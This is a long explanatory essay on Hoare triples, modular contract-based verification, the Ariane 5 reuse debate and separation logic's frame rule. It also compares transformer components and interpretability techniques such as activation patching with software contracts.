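# Compositional and assume-guarantee reasoning in software verification, and whether trained neural networks have anything like contracts

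## What is a proof about a program, and what are the parts of a trained network?

Software verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of its intended behaviour. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proofs about whole large programs quickly become unmanageable, so verifiers work compositionally, proving that each part satisfies a stated contract and then combining these proofs into one about the whole program. A contract consists of an assumption about what the part receives, a guarantee about what it returns, and a frame condition, which states what the part may change and implies that it leaves everything else alone. When parts depend on each other, so that the proof of each must assume something about the other, the method is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

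A trained neural network also has parts. The large language models behind today's chatbots consist of many layers, each containing smaller components. Engineers chose this layout, but training determines what each component does. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the network's numerical weights until it predicts text well, and it produces no documentation. Asking whether anything between these components resembles a contract requires some vocabulary from both fields, of which software verification is the older.

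### Assertions and triples

Alan Turing had the basic idea in 1949. He told a conference in Cambridge that a programmer should supply "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow, as Apt and Olderog (2019) recount in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a formal method. He drew the program as a flowchart, attached a proposition to every connection between commands, and required a proof for each command that if the proposition on the way in is true, so is the proposition on the way out. By induction, if the program starts with a true proposition, every proposition it reaches later is true.

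In 1969 Tony Hoare carried the method over from flowcharts to ordinary program text. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out a notation and a handful of rules. The state of a program at a given moment is the value of each of its variables, for instance x = 17 and y = 5. An assertion is a formula about the state. A Hoare triple, in the form now standard, is

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of code, the assertion P is its precondition and the assertion Q its postcondition. It means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, give {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} as a small valid example; the symbol := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.

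A triple that includes the condition "and C finishes" expresses partial correctness, so a program that never finishes satisfies it for any Q. Total correctness also requires every run starting from a state where P holds to finish.

The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition. For Q to hold after v := e, Q with e in place of every v must hold before it. For the postcondition y > 1 and the command y := x + 1, the substitution gives x + 1 > 1, which simplifies to x > 0, the precondition in the example. The sequencing rule combines two triples when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second, so {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q} give {P} C1; C2 {Q}. The consequence rule lets a verifier strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition, since code that works whenever x > 0 also works when x > 5.

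A proof about a loop uses a loop invariant, an assertion that each pass through the loop preserves. The command "while B do C" repeats C as long as the condition B holds. An assertion I is an invariant of this loop if {I and B} C {I}, meaning that a pass that starts with I true also ends with I true. If I holds before the loop, it still holds after any number of passes, and B is false when the loop ends. The rule therefore concludes {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

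### A worked proof

Hoare's example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All variables hold non-negative integers.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 as q goes from 0 to 3, and then the loop stops. For each pair of values, r + y·q equals 17. The equation x = r + y·q is the loop's invariant, and the proof has to establish it for all x and y.

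1. Work backwards from the invariant through q := 0. Writing 0 for q gives {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q}.
2. Continue backwards through r := x. Writing x for r gives {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0}. The precondition is now a fact of arithmetic, so the consequence rule replaces it with "true", meaning no assumption at all.
3. Sequencing joins these: {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q}. The invariant holds when the loop begins.
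4. Take the loop body the same way. Going back through q := q + 1 turns the invariant into x = r + y·(q + 1), and going back through r := r − y turns that into x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1). Whenever y ≤ r, this is the same equation as x = r + y·q. So the body preserves the invariant.
5. The loop rule gives {x = r + y·q} while … {x = r + y·q and not y ≤ r}.
6. Sequencing joins steps 3 and 5. Starting from any state, if the program finishes, then x = r + y·q and r < y.

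Hoare's proof of this took twelve lines, and he conceded that it was "excessively tedious". A machine can do the substitutions and the algebra, but finding x = r + y·q is harder, and Apt and Olderog call its discovery essential to the proof. They also state the theorem that makes such a proof worthwhile, which is that the rules are sound. Every triple they yield is true in the partial sense, provided that the arithmetical facts used in the proof are true.

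Partial correctness does not require a program to halt. With y = 0 the loop subtracts nothing, r never falls, and the program runs for ever without violating its specification. To prove total correctness, Apt and Olderog assume y > 0 at the start, add r ≥ 0 and y > 0 to the invariant, and name a quantity, here r, that decreases on every pass but cannot drop below zero. Floyd had already proved termination in this way, using a quantity that cannot decrease for ever.

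The postcondition also allows the program to change x and y, which is easier to overlook. The assignments x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0 meet the specification without dividing anything, since 0 = 0 + 1·0 and 0 < 1. A proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so the specification also needs a frame condition, which requires x and y to keep their values.

### Why checking the whole program does not scale

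A path is one route through a program, with one choice at every branch. Each conditional statement can double the number of paths, which is the main bottleneck that *Empc* (2025) addresses for tools that explore programs path by path. Suppose a program calls n procedures one after another and each procedure has k paths. Any path through one procedure can follow any path through the procedure before it, so the whole program has k × k × … × k = kⁿ paths. If a verifier checks each procedure alone, the total is only n × k. With k = 4:

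| Procedures in a row (n) | Paths through the whole program (4ⁿ) | Paths to check one procedure at a time (4n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 80 |

Checking the twenty-procedure program at a million paths per second takes about thirteen days. With ten more procedures of the same kind, it takes more than 36,000 years, while checking each procedure separately raises the number of paths from 80 to 120.

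A verifier can add the path counts of successive procedures, where enumeration must multiply them, because the proof about the seventh procedure assumes only that procedure's precondition. It doesn't matter which of the 4,096 routes led there, as long as each procedure's postcondition establishes the precondition of the next. In modular verification, the general form of this method, a verifier checks each procedure against its own contract, using only the contracts of the procedures it calls. *VERDICT* (2026) uses the example of a C function that swaps two array entries. Its contract requires that both locations be writable, ensures that their values are swapped, and allows no other location to change.

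Real tools can achieve this saving under certain conditions. *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2007) describes an automatic tester that explores functions separately and summarises each by preconditions and postconditions. If a program has n functions, each with at most b paths, the tester explores at most n × b paths, while a tester that treats the program as one flat function may face exponentially many. The gain is slight on a toy program with two functions, one of which searches a string of up to ten characters, where the compositional tester needed 23 runs instead of 29. On part of an open-source message parser, its number of runs grew only linearly with the size of the message. However, some of the work shifts to solving the summaries, which are logical formulas that grow with b and can take time exponential in b to solve in the worst case.

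Tools that encode all paths in a single formula avoid the enumeration but still repeat work. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a technique that copies out every loop a fixed number of times and passes the resulting formula to an automatic solver. For a function with a loop bound of ten, called from ten places, direct checking took 42.0 seconds. Modular checking, which checks the body once against its contract and uses the contract at each call, took 1.8 seconds. With one call to one small function, modular checking was slower, at 378 milliseconds against 147. When Wang and colleagues deliberately weakened the postcondition of a correct function, the direct check passed but the modular check reported an error that did not exist, because the weakened contract no longer implied the property they wanted of the caller.

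So a proof needs contracts that are strong enough to support it. Ding and colleagues list writing contracts as one of the main remaining obstacles to verifying large systems, now that other tools have automated much of the proof work.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms that suit a comparison with programs. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it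 is the sum of the initial vector and everything earlier layers have added.

Layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions: it computes weights over the current token and those before it, forms a weighted sum of what it reads from their streams, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at the current token. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (each of these units is a neuron), and maps the result back to the size of the stream. For a stream x, one block computes

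x_next = x + (sum of head outputs) + (MLP output)

where the heads read x and the MLP reads x with the head outputs already added. Elhage and colleagues leave out of this picture a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that comes before each read.

If we compare a network to a program, x is the state and each block is an assignment to it. But a program's variables have names, and the dimensions of the residual stream do not. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a network with identical behaviour, so no single entry of the vector need mean anything by itself. The stream also has few dimensions for the number of components that use it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model there are a hundred upstream neurons for every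 dimension. Attention heads often work in small subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions and can avoid interfering with one another, but the architecture does not force them to. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream, where every later layer can read it, until another component cancels it. This raises the same problem as shared memory does in software.

### Ablation, patching and KL divergence

Researchers can inspect every weight in a trained network, but they cannot read off a component's purpose, so they mostly look for it by changing the network and watching the output. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a neutral value, to see what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average output over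 a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value it took in another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", substitutes the saved output, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the MLP deals with landmarks or facts about them. Ablating the same MLP might spoil the answer for other reasons, for example because the MLP also registers that the sentence is in English. Patching from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the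 other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the component. If the behaviour needs two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one disrupts it.

KL divergence measures how much an intervention changes the model's output. For original probabilities p and altered probabilities q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the intact model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and the ablated model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23, using natural logarithms. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), its advantage is that it accounts for the full output distribution rather than the score of one token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*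 (2023) instead recommends using the difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one when locating the components behind a particular answer.

These measurements all depend on the choice of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts used. In that respect a patching result is closer to a test than to a proof of a Hoare triple, which covers every state that satisfies P.

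### Where would a contract come from?

Hoare's rules can be applied to a transformer. Each block is an assignment to x, and sequencing applies to a pair of blocks just as it does to a pair of commands. The difficulty is finding a useful R, the assertion that holds between the two blocks. R can always state that the stream now holds exactly what the earlier block computes, but that assertion is as complicated as the block itself and saves no work. In software, a useful R comes from what the programmer meant the code to do. Elhage and colleagues compare their project to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The analogy describes the work fairly, but most compiled programs began as source code that somebody wrote, and a trained network did not.

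A contract derived from finished code can repeat the code's mistakes. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a C compiler that Anthropic generated using its coding agent. One function in it wrongly rejected the keyword "nullptr". A specification that a language model derived from the function's code included the mistake as if it were intended, but a specification derived from the code that calls the function did not. Software has contracts because people wrote them, but nobody wrote any for a trained network, so we have to ask whether anything else can serve the same purpose.

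## How does a contract let a procedure be verified once and used everywhere?

A procedure is a named piece of code that the rest of a program can run by calling it, usually with input values called arguments. A large program may call one procedure from hundreds of places, but with modular verification, the verifier examines its body only once.

### The rule for a call

The documentation of Sireum, a software verification project, uses a small procedure called incBy. It adds its argument y to a variable x that the whole program shares, and returns the new value of x. Its contract, with "old x" for the value of x when the call begins, is:

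```
requires  y > 0
modifies  x
ensures   x = old x + y,  x > old x,  result = x
```

Suppose a caller runs z := incBy(a) with a = 4. The verifier substitutes a for y in the precondition, which gives a > 0, and has to prove this from the facts available at that point. Next it discards all its facts about x, because the frame condition allows x to change. Then it adds the postcondition, so that x = old x + 4 and z = x. It keeps a = 4, because the contract does not list a among the things that may change. It adds no other facts, even if the body has other properties useful to the caller.

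When checking the body, the verifier instead assumes the precondition y > 0 and must prove that the postcondition holds after x := x + y and the return. It must also prove that the body changes no shared variable except x.

| | Precondition | Postcondition | Frame condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each call | prove | assume | assume |
| In the body, once | assume | prove | prove |

*Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, a manual page for the C verifier ESBMC, calls the two rows "replace" and "enforce". It notes that the work required for a proof built this way does not grow sharply with call depth.

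Substituting a caller's variables into a contract is not always safe. When Hoare extended his rules to procedures in *Procedures and Parameters* (1971), he restricted the arguments a caller may pass. In the form that Apt and Olderog give, the variables that the procedure may change must all be different, and none of them may appear in the arguments it only reads. Suppose a procedure sets x to v + 1, with the postcondition x = v + 1. If a caller passes the same variable a for both x and v, the postcondition becomes a = a + 1, which no number satisfies, and the verifier could prove anything from it. This happens because x and v now refer to the same location. Pointers make this much harder to rule out, and the next section covers them.

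### Why this is sound, even for recursion

If no procedure calls itself, directly or through others, we can order the procedures so that each one calls only those before it. The first calls nothing, so its proof relies on no contracts. The proof of the second relies at most on the contract of the first, which has already been proved, and so on. At each call, the caller's proof shows that the precondition holds, and the proof of the callee's body covers every state that satisfies the precondition. The postcondition that the caller assumes is therefore true whenever the call returns.

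A recursive procedure calls itself, so no such order exists. Here is one that doubles a number by repeated addition:

```
double(n):  if n = 0 then return 0
            else return double(n − 1) + 2
requires  n ≥ 0
ensures   result = 2n
```

Hoare's rule for recursive procedures permits "the use of the desired conclusion as a hypothesis" while proving the body. If n = 0, the result is 0, which is 2n. Otherwise n is at least 1, so n − 1 ≥ 0 and the recursive call meets the precondition. By hypothesis it returns 2(n − 1), and adding 2 gives 2n.

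This reasoning is an induction on how deeply the calls nest, so it isn't circular. A run that finishes contains only finitely many nested calls. The innermost call returns without making another call, so its correctness doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The call around it relies on the hypothesis only for the innermost call, which we have already shown to be correct, and the same argument continues outwards to the original call.

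The induction covers only runs that finish. If a procedure's entire body is a call to itself, we can prove that it satisfies the postcondition 0 = 1, because the hypothesis supplies that postcondition immediately. The triple is still true in the partial sense, because the procedure never returns. As with loops, total correctness requires a quantity that keeps falling but never drops below zero. Apt and Olderog give a rule that lets the prover use the hypothesis only for calls where this quantity is smaller than it was on entry. For double, that quantity can be n. For the procedure that only calls itself, no such quantity exists, so the proof fails, as it should. These rules are easy to get wrong. Pierre America and Frank de Boer found that one published proof system for the total correctness of recursive procedures was unsound, and repaired it.

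Researchers took a surprisingly long time to confirm that the proofs stay small. Apt and de Boer (2019), in *Reasoning about call-by-value*, presented a sound system for recursive procedures with local variables, in which a procedure receives copies of its arguments' values, as in most languages today. Proofs in their system grow linearly with the length of the program. They argue that nobody had proposed a system with these properties before, despite decades of intensive research.

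### Too weak and too strong

The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows what happens when a contract leaves something out. It defines a procedure for the absolute value of an integer and a second procedure that calls it ("method" is Dafny's word for a procedure). In simplified notation, with y for the result of Abs, they are:

```
Abs(x):     if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x
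ensures     y ≥ 0

Testing():  v := Abs(3)
            assert v ≥ 0
            assert v = 3
```

The verifier accepts the first assertion, since it repeats the postcondition, and rejects the second. The body of Abs does return 3 for an input of 3, but the verifier doesn't use that body when it checks Testing, and the contract guarantees only that v is at least 0. A body consisting of y := 0 would also satisfy the contract, and it would make the second assertion false. The verifier has to reject the assertion because a proof about Testing must hold for every implementation that the contract allows.

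A rule in Hoare's 1971 paper makes this exact. Suppose a caller wants R to hold after a call and knows only the procedure's precondition P and postcondition Q. In a simple case like this one, the contract guarantees R if P holds before the call and Q implies R for every value the call might return. Here P is "true", Q is 0 ≤ v and R is v = 3. Since v = 7 satisfies Q but not R, the caller can't guarantee R from this contract, whatever it does before the call.

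The tutorial first adds "if 0 ≤ x then y = x" to the contract. This makes the assertion about Abs(3) provable, but still allows any non-negative answer when x is negative. Adding "if x < 0 then y = −x" determines the result for every input. The contract is now nearly a copy of the body, as the tutorial points out. To address this, it defines the absolute value as a mathematical function, whose definition the verifier may unfold wherever it appears, and states the contract of Abs in terms of that function.

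A precondition can also be too restrictive to be useful. One of the tutorial's exercises keeps the complete postconditions of Abs but replaces the body with y := x + 2. The task is to find a precondition that makes the method correct, and the only usable one is x = −1, since −1 + 2 = 1. With the body y := x + 1, the equation x + 1 = −x has no integer solution, so the method verifies only under the precondition "false", which makes it formally correct but means no caller can ever use it.

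A contract can also promise too much. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) describes a bag, a container whose "get" operation removes and returns some element. The contract deliberately leaves open which element, so an implementer may return the newest, as a stack does, or the oldest, as a queue does. If the contract required the newest, callers could prove more, but a queue would no longer qualify, even for callers who don't care about the order. A contract that repeats everything the body does would give callers the most to work with, but any change to the body could then invalidate all of their proofs. A contract can be useful without describing everything. For example, Sireum's documentation includes a factorial procedure whose contract only requires a non-negative argument and promises nothing about the result.

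### From Hoare's rule to working languages

Hoare and M. Foley gave Hoare's rules a serious test in the year he published them by proving the sorting program Quicksort correct. Quicksort rearranges an array so that the smaller elements come before the larger ones, then calls itself on each part. Foley and Hoare's specification was to sort the elements from position m to position n and leave the others untouched. The proof needs the second requirement, called a frame condition, because without it, sorting the right-hand part could scramble the left-hand part that the program has just sorted.

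Bertrand Meyer made such specifications part of everyday programming with his language Eiffel, and called the practice design by contract. An Eiffel routine states its precondition after the word "require" and its postcondition after "ensure". A class, which bundles data with the routines that work on it, can also have an invariant, a condition that every routine may rely on when it starts and must restore before it returns. For a bag with limited capacity, the invariant might be that the number of elements does not exceed that capacity. Contracts also help locate bugs, because a false precondition means the bug is in the caller and a false postcondition means it is in the routine.

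Eiffel mainly checks its contracts at run time. The compiler can turn each one into a test, and a violation raises an exception, which interrupts normal execution. This is easy to adopt and catches mistakes near their source, but it covers only the runs that take place, and the tests slow the program. A proved contract covers every permitted input and adds no run-time overhead, but somebody has to write contracts and loop invariants strong enough for the proof to succeed. The same notation can serve both purposes, so saying that a program "has contracts" doesn't make clear whether they are checked at run time or proved.

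The Java Modelling Language (JML) adds contracts to Java inside specially marked comments, which the ordinary compiler ignores. Its clauses cover preconditions, postconditions and, under the keyword "assignable", frame conditions. Some JML tools compile the clauses into run-time tests, while others try to prove them.

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada for critical software such as avionics. It adds data-flow contracts, in which a procedure can declare which shared variables it reads and writes, and which inputs each of its outputs may depend on. The tools check these declarations against the code even if nobody has written a postcondition. They can then try to prove the absence of run-time errors, meaning that no arithmetic result is too large for its type, no division is by zero and no array index is out of range. Such a proof doesn't show that the program computes the right answer, but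 the programmer doesn't have to think of the conditions to prove, because every operation comes with its own safety condition.

By default, Dafny won't compile a program until its verifier has proved every method against its contract. The verifier translates the program and its contracts into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic prover (SMT solver) for formulas that involve arithmetic and similar theories. A "modifies" clause lists the objects in shared memory that a method may change. In *A Guide to Dafny*, Koenig and Leino contrast verified contracts with comments, because nothing guarantees that someone who changes a method will update its comment to match.

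Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems*, reviewed 288 publications and reported that industry had not yet widely adopted contract-based design. Among the studies that named a programming language, 64 used Java and five used Eiffel.

### Replacing one implementation with another

Since callers rely only on the contract, a programmer can rewrite the body of a procedure and verify it against the old contract without redoing any other proof. Often the replacement has its own contract, and it is safe to use if that contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. By the consequence rule, if the old precondition P implies the new one P′, and the new postcondition Q′ implies the old one Q, then {P′} C {Q′} gives {P} C {Q}, the contract the callers rely on. The replacement must also stay within the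 old frame condition.

Liskov and Wing turned this into a definition of when one type of object is a behavioural subtype of another, so that a program written for the general type also works with the more specific one. Ordinary type checking can't ensure this, because a stack and a queue can both have a "put" that accepts an integer and a "get" that returns one, so a type checker would accept either in place of the other. If a program puts in 1 and then 2, "get" returns 2 from the stack and 1 from the queue. A program that depends on getting the newest element back therefore breaks if given a queue.

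Their example of two bags with different capacities breaks the rule for preconditions. A large bag has room for 2³² elements and a small bag for 20. Calling "put" on a bag that already holds 20 elements is legal if the bag is large but not if it is small. The small bag's "put" has the stronger precondition, so a small bag can't stand in for a large one, even though it may look like a special case of it.

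Comparing preconditions and postconditions is still not enough when several users share an object. Liskov and Wing imagine a window on a screen with a single operation, "move", whose precondition allows only moves up and to the right. Someone who uses this window can prove that it never drifts down or left. A new kind of window has the same operation without the precondition, so it assumes less, guarantees the same, and passes the comparison. But a second user, who knows that this is the new kind, can move it down and to the left, which makes the first user's conclusion false. Liskov and Wing suggest either specifying in the contract how an object may change over its lifetime, and requiring every subtype to respect that, or requiring the preconditions to match exactly. Researchers who swap components of a neural network also have to decide whether the replacement is good enough, but they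 have no written contract to compare it against.

### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. The horizontal bias, a value related to horizontal velocity, grew too large to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The conversion raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. A backup unit running identical software had already failed in the same way. The calculation had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

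The developers had identified seven variables at risk in such conversions and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they judged that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the Ariane 5 crash a reuse specification error. The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. In Eiffel, they wrote, the conversion routine would have carried the precondition horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias, which they thought would probably have prevented the crash. Testing with the checks switched on might have caught the error, but they mainly emphasized review, because reviewers would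 have compared every call with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 did not satisfy it.

Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disputed each step of this argument in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He pointed out that the precondition itself was wrong. It applied to an integer, but the failure happened during the conversion from a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have crashed before reaching the check. The precondition also set no lower limit, so it would have accepted a bias of −40,000, which doesn't fit into 16 bits either. Developers who considered an overflow improbable might not have written the precondition at all. Even if they had, reviewers would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to notice the violation, and the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Garlington thought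 an integrated test with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault without any contracts.

Checking the contract in flight would not have helped either. Jézéquel and Meyer themselves thought performance limits would probably have ruled it out, and a violated precondition raises an exception, which in this system shut down the processor.

Robert Dewar, a prominent advocate of Ada, found the general point about complete interfaces reasonable but the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since almost any extra care in the right place would have avoided the crash. Jézéquel replied that he and Meyer had never meant that design by contract was either sufficient or necessary. He wrote that it was necessary to check a part's specification before reusing it in a new setting. This claim is weaker than "probably yes", and the Inquiry Board's findings support it. The Board noted that the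 unit's specification did not mention the restrictions imposed by its implementation, and that declaring them would have revealed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. In a later exchange, Meyer and Gillon (2000), David Gillon objected that the project had reused a complete hardware unit, not a software module, so the engineers would have had no occasion to read a contract inside its code. If so, the restrictions should have been declared in the unit's specification.

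A proof tool would have removed one weakness in Jézéquel and Meyer's argument, its reliance on a developer thinking of the precondition. A prover like SPARK's has to show that every converted value fits its new type. The code alone could not have established this for the horizontal bias, which depends on measured velocity, so the engineers would have had to write down an assumption about the flight. Somebody would still have had to compare that assumption with Ariane 5's trajectory, because no prover could do so while the trajectory was missing from the specification.

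## How do proofs stay local when parts share memory?

The frame condition of incBy names one variable, x, so a caller keeps every fact that doesn't mention x. This works because different variables occupy different places in memory. Most large programs also use pointers, which are variables that hold the address of another place in memory, called a cell. The notation [x] means the contents of the cell whose address x holds. If [y] is 3 and the program runs [x] := 7, then [y] stays 3 when x and y hold different addresses but becomes 7 when they hold the same address, even though the command doesn't mention y. Two names for one cell are called aliases.

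Hoare logic uses the rule of constancy to carry unaffected facts through a proof. From {P} C {Q} it infers {P and R} C {Q and R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that appears in R. Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, calls this rule vital for scalability because it extends a proof about a few variables to a program with many. He then shows that the rule fails for programs with pointers. The command [x] := 7 assigns to no variable, since it changes the cell x points to and not x itself. The rule would therefore let a verifier add "[y] = 3" to both the precondition and the postcondition, but the new postcondition is false whenever x = y.

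The obvious repair is to add x ≠ y to the precondition. With n pointers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must be distinct, which is 45 for ten pointers and 4,950 for a hundred. The problem is worse for linked structures such as lists, in which each cell holds a value and the address of the next cell. To prove that a short loop reverses a list in place, Reynolds must include in the invariant the condition that no cell is reachable from both the reversed part and the part still to be reversed. If the program has another list that the loop should leave unchanged, the invariant must also require that this list shares no cell with either part. The contract of a reversal procedure would then depend on what else is in memory, which defeats the purpose of modular verification.

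### The separating conjunction

Around 2000 John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic that builds on an early idea of Rod Burstall's. It divides a program's state into a store, which gives the value of each variable, and a heap, which gives the contents of each allocated cell. Its assertions describe a heap that may be only a portion of the whole memory. There are three new forms:

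- emp holds if the heap has no cells.
- x ↦ v, read "x points to v", holds if the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that cell contains v. If the contents don't matter, we write x ↦ −.
- P * Q, the separating conjunction, read "P and separately Q", holds if the heap can be divided into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q.

*A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)* (O'Hearn, 2012) gives the example of a heap with two cells. Cell 10 contains 42 and cell 42 contains 10, while x is 10 and y is 42. The assertion x ↦ y * y ↦ x is true because cell 10 alone satisfies the left half and cell 42 alone satisfies the right. But x ↦ 7 * x ↦ 7 is false for every heap, since the same cell can't be in both parts. So x ↦ 7 * y ↦ 3 implies x ≠ y, and a hundred such assertions joined by stars imply all 4,950 pairwise inequalities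 between their addresses. Apart from what it says about the lists' contents, Reynolds's invariant for three lists that share nothing becomes list(i) * list(j) * list(k).

The separating conjunction also differs from "and" in that P * Q doesn't imply P. The assertion x ↦ 7 describes a heap with one cell, so it is false of a heap with two. A proof therefore has to account for every cell it starts with. The star divides only the heap. Both sides share the store, so a fact about variables alone, such as t = 3, can hold on both.

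### The frame rule

O'Hearn proposed a replacement for the rule of constancy, called the frame rule:

from {P} C {Q} infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that appears in R.

The assertion R is called the frame, after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is the problem of describing an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. The side condition is necessary because the star doesn't divide the store. For example, the triple {emp} x := 5 {emp} is valid, but without the side condition we could add the frame x ↦ 2 and conclude that x still points to a cell containing 2, even though x now holds the address 5.

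With this rule, a contract needs no separate frame condition for the heap. If the precondition is x ↦ −, the procedure may change that one cell and any cells it allocates itself, and nothing else. The axioms for single commands are correspondingly small. For variables t and x that differ, three of them are:

```
{x ↦ −}  [x] := v   {x ↦ v}
{x ↦ v}  t := [x]   {x ↦ v and t = v}
{x ↦ −}  free(x)    {emp}
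```

Each mentions only the cell that the command uses, and the frame rule supplies the rest of memory.

A procedure that swaps the contents of two cells shows how they combine. Purdue University's *Separation Logic* (2026), a set of lecture slides, proves it with an assertion between every two commands. Slightly expanded, the proof is:

```
    {x ↦ a * y ↦ b}
1.  t := [x]
    {x ↦ a * y ↦ b  and  t = a}
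2.  s := [y]
    {x ↦ a * y ↦ b  and  t = a  and  s = b}
3.  [x] := s
    {x ↦ b * y ↦ b  and  t = a  and  s = b}
4.  [y] := t
    {x ↦ b * y ↦ a}
```

1. The axiom for reading applies to the cell at x. The frame is y ↦ b.
2. The same axiom applies to the cell at y. The frame is x ↦ a together with t = a, and the command assigns to neither x nor t.
3. The axiom for writing turns x ↦ a into x ↦ s, which is x ↦ b because s = b. The frame includes y ↦ b. In Hoare logic the verifier would have to ask here whether the write also changed [y].
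4. The axiom for writing turns y ↦ b into y ↦ t, which is y ↦ a, with x ↦ b in the frame. The consequence rule then drops the facts about t and s.

Now suppose that a caller swaps two cells in a program that also has a cell z containing 9 and a list starting at k. We take z ↦ 9 * list(k) as the frame, and one use of the rule gives

In separation logic, {x ↦ a * y ↦ b * z ↦ 9 * list(k)} swap(x, y) {x ↦ b * y ↦ a * z ↦ 9 * list(k)} means that swap(x, y) exchanges the values stored at x and y, while z still holds 9 and k still points to a list. The * means that these parts of memory don't overlap.

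With the frame rule, a proof takes no more steps for a frame of a million cells than for a frame of one. According to the Purdue slides, the rule makes the size of a proof depend on the footprint, meaning the cells a command uses, rather than on the size of the heap.

The contract rules out swap(x, x), even though swapping a cell with itself changes nothing. The call can't satisfy the precondition because x ↦ a * x ↦ b is always false. A caller who needs this case needs a second contract, with the precondition "x = y and x ↦ a".

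### Framing a whole procedure

The same rule works for recursive calls. O'Hearn's primer proves a procedure that frees every node of a binary tree, where each node holds the addresses of a left and a right subtree. The assertion tree(p) means emp if p isn't a pointer. Otherwise it means that, for some i and j, p ↦ (i, j) * tree(i) * tree(j). The stars ensure that the subtrees don't overlap each other or the root. The contract is {tree(p)} dispose(p) {emp}. If p isn't a pointer, the procedure does nothing, and tree(p) is already emp. Otherwise it reads the two addresses into i and j and continues as follows:

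```
{p ↦ (i, j) * tree(i) * tree(j)}
dispose(i)
{p ↦ (i, j) * tree(j)}
dispose(j)
{p ↦ (i, j)}
free(p)
{emp}
```

As with the procedure double, the proof assumes the contract for the recursive calls. The contract of dispose(i) mentions only tree(i), so p ↦ (i, j) * tree(j) is the frame, which the call leaves unchanged. If the programmer forgot the last command, the proof would end with p ↦ (i, j), which doesn't imply emp, so a verifier would report the memory leak.

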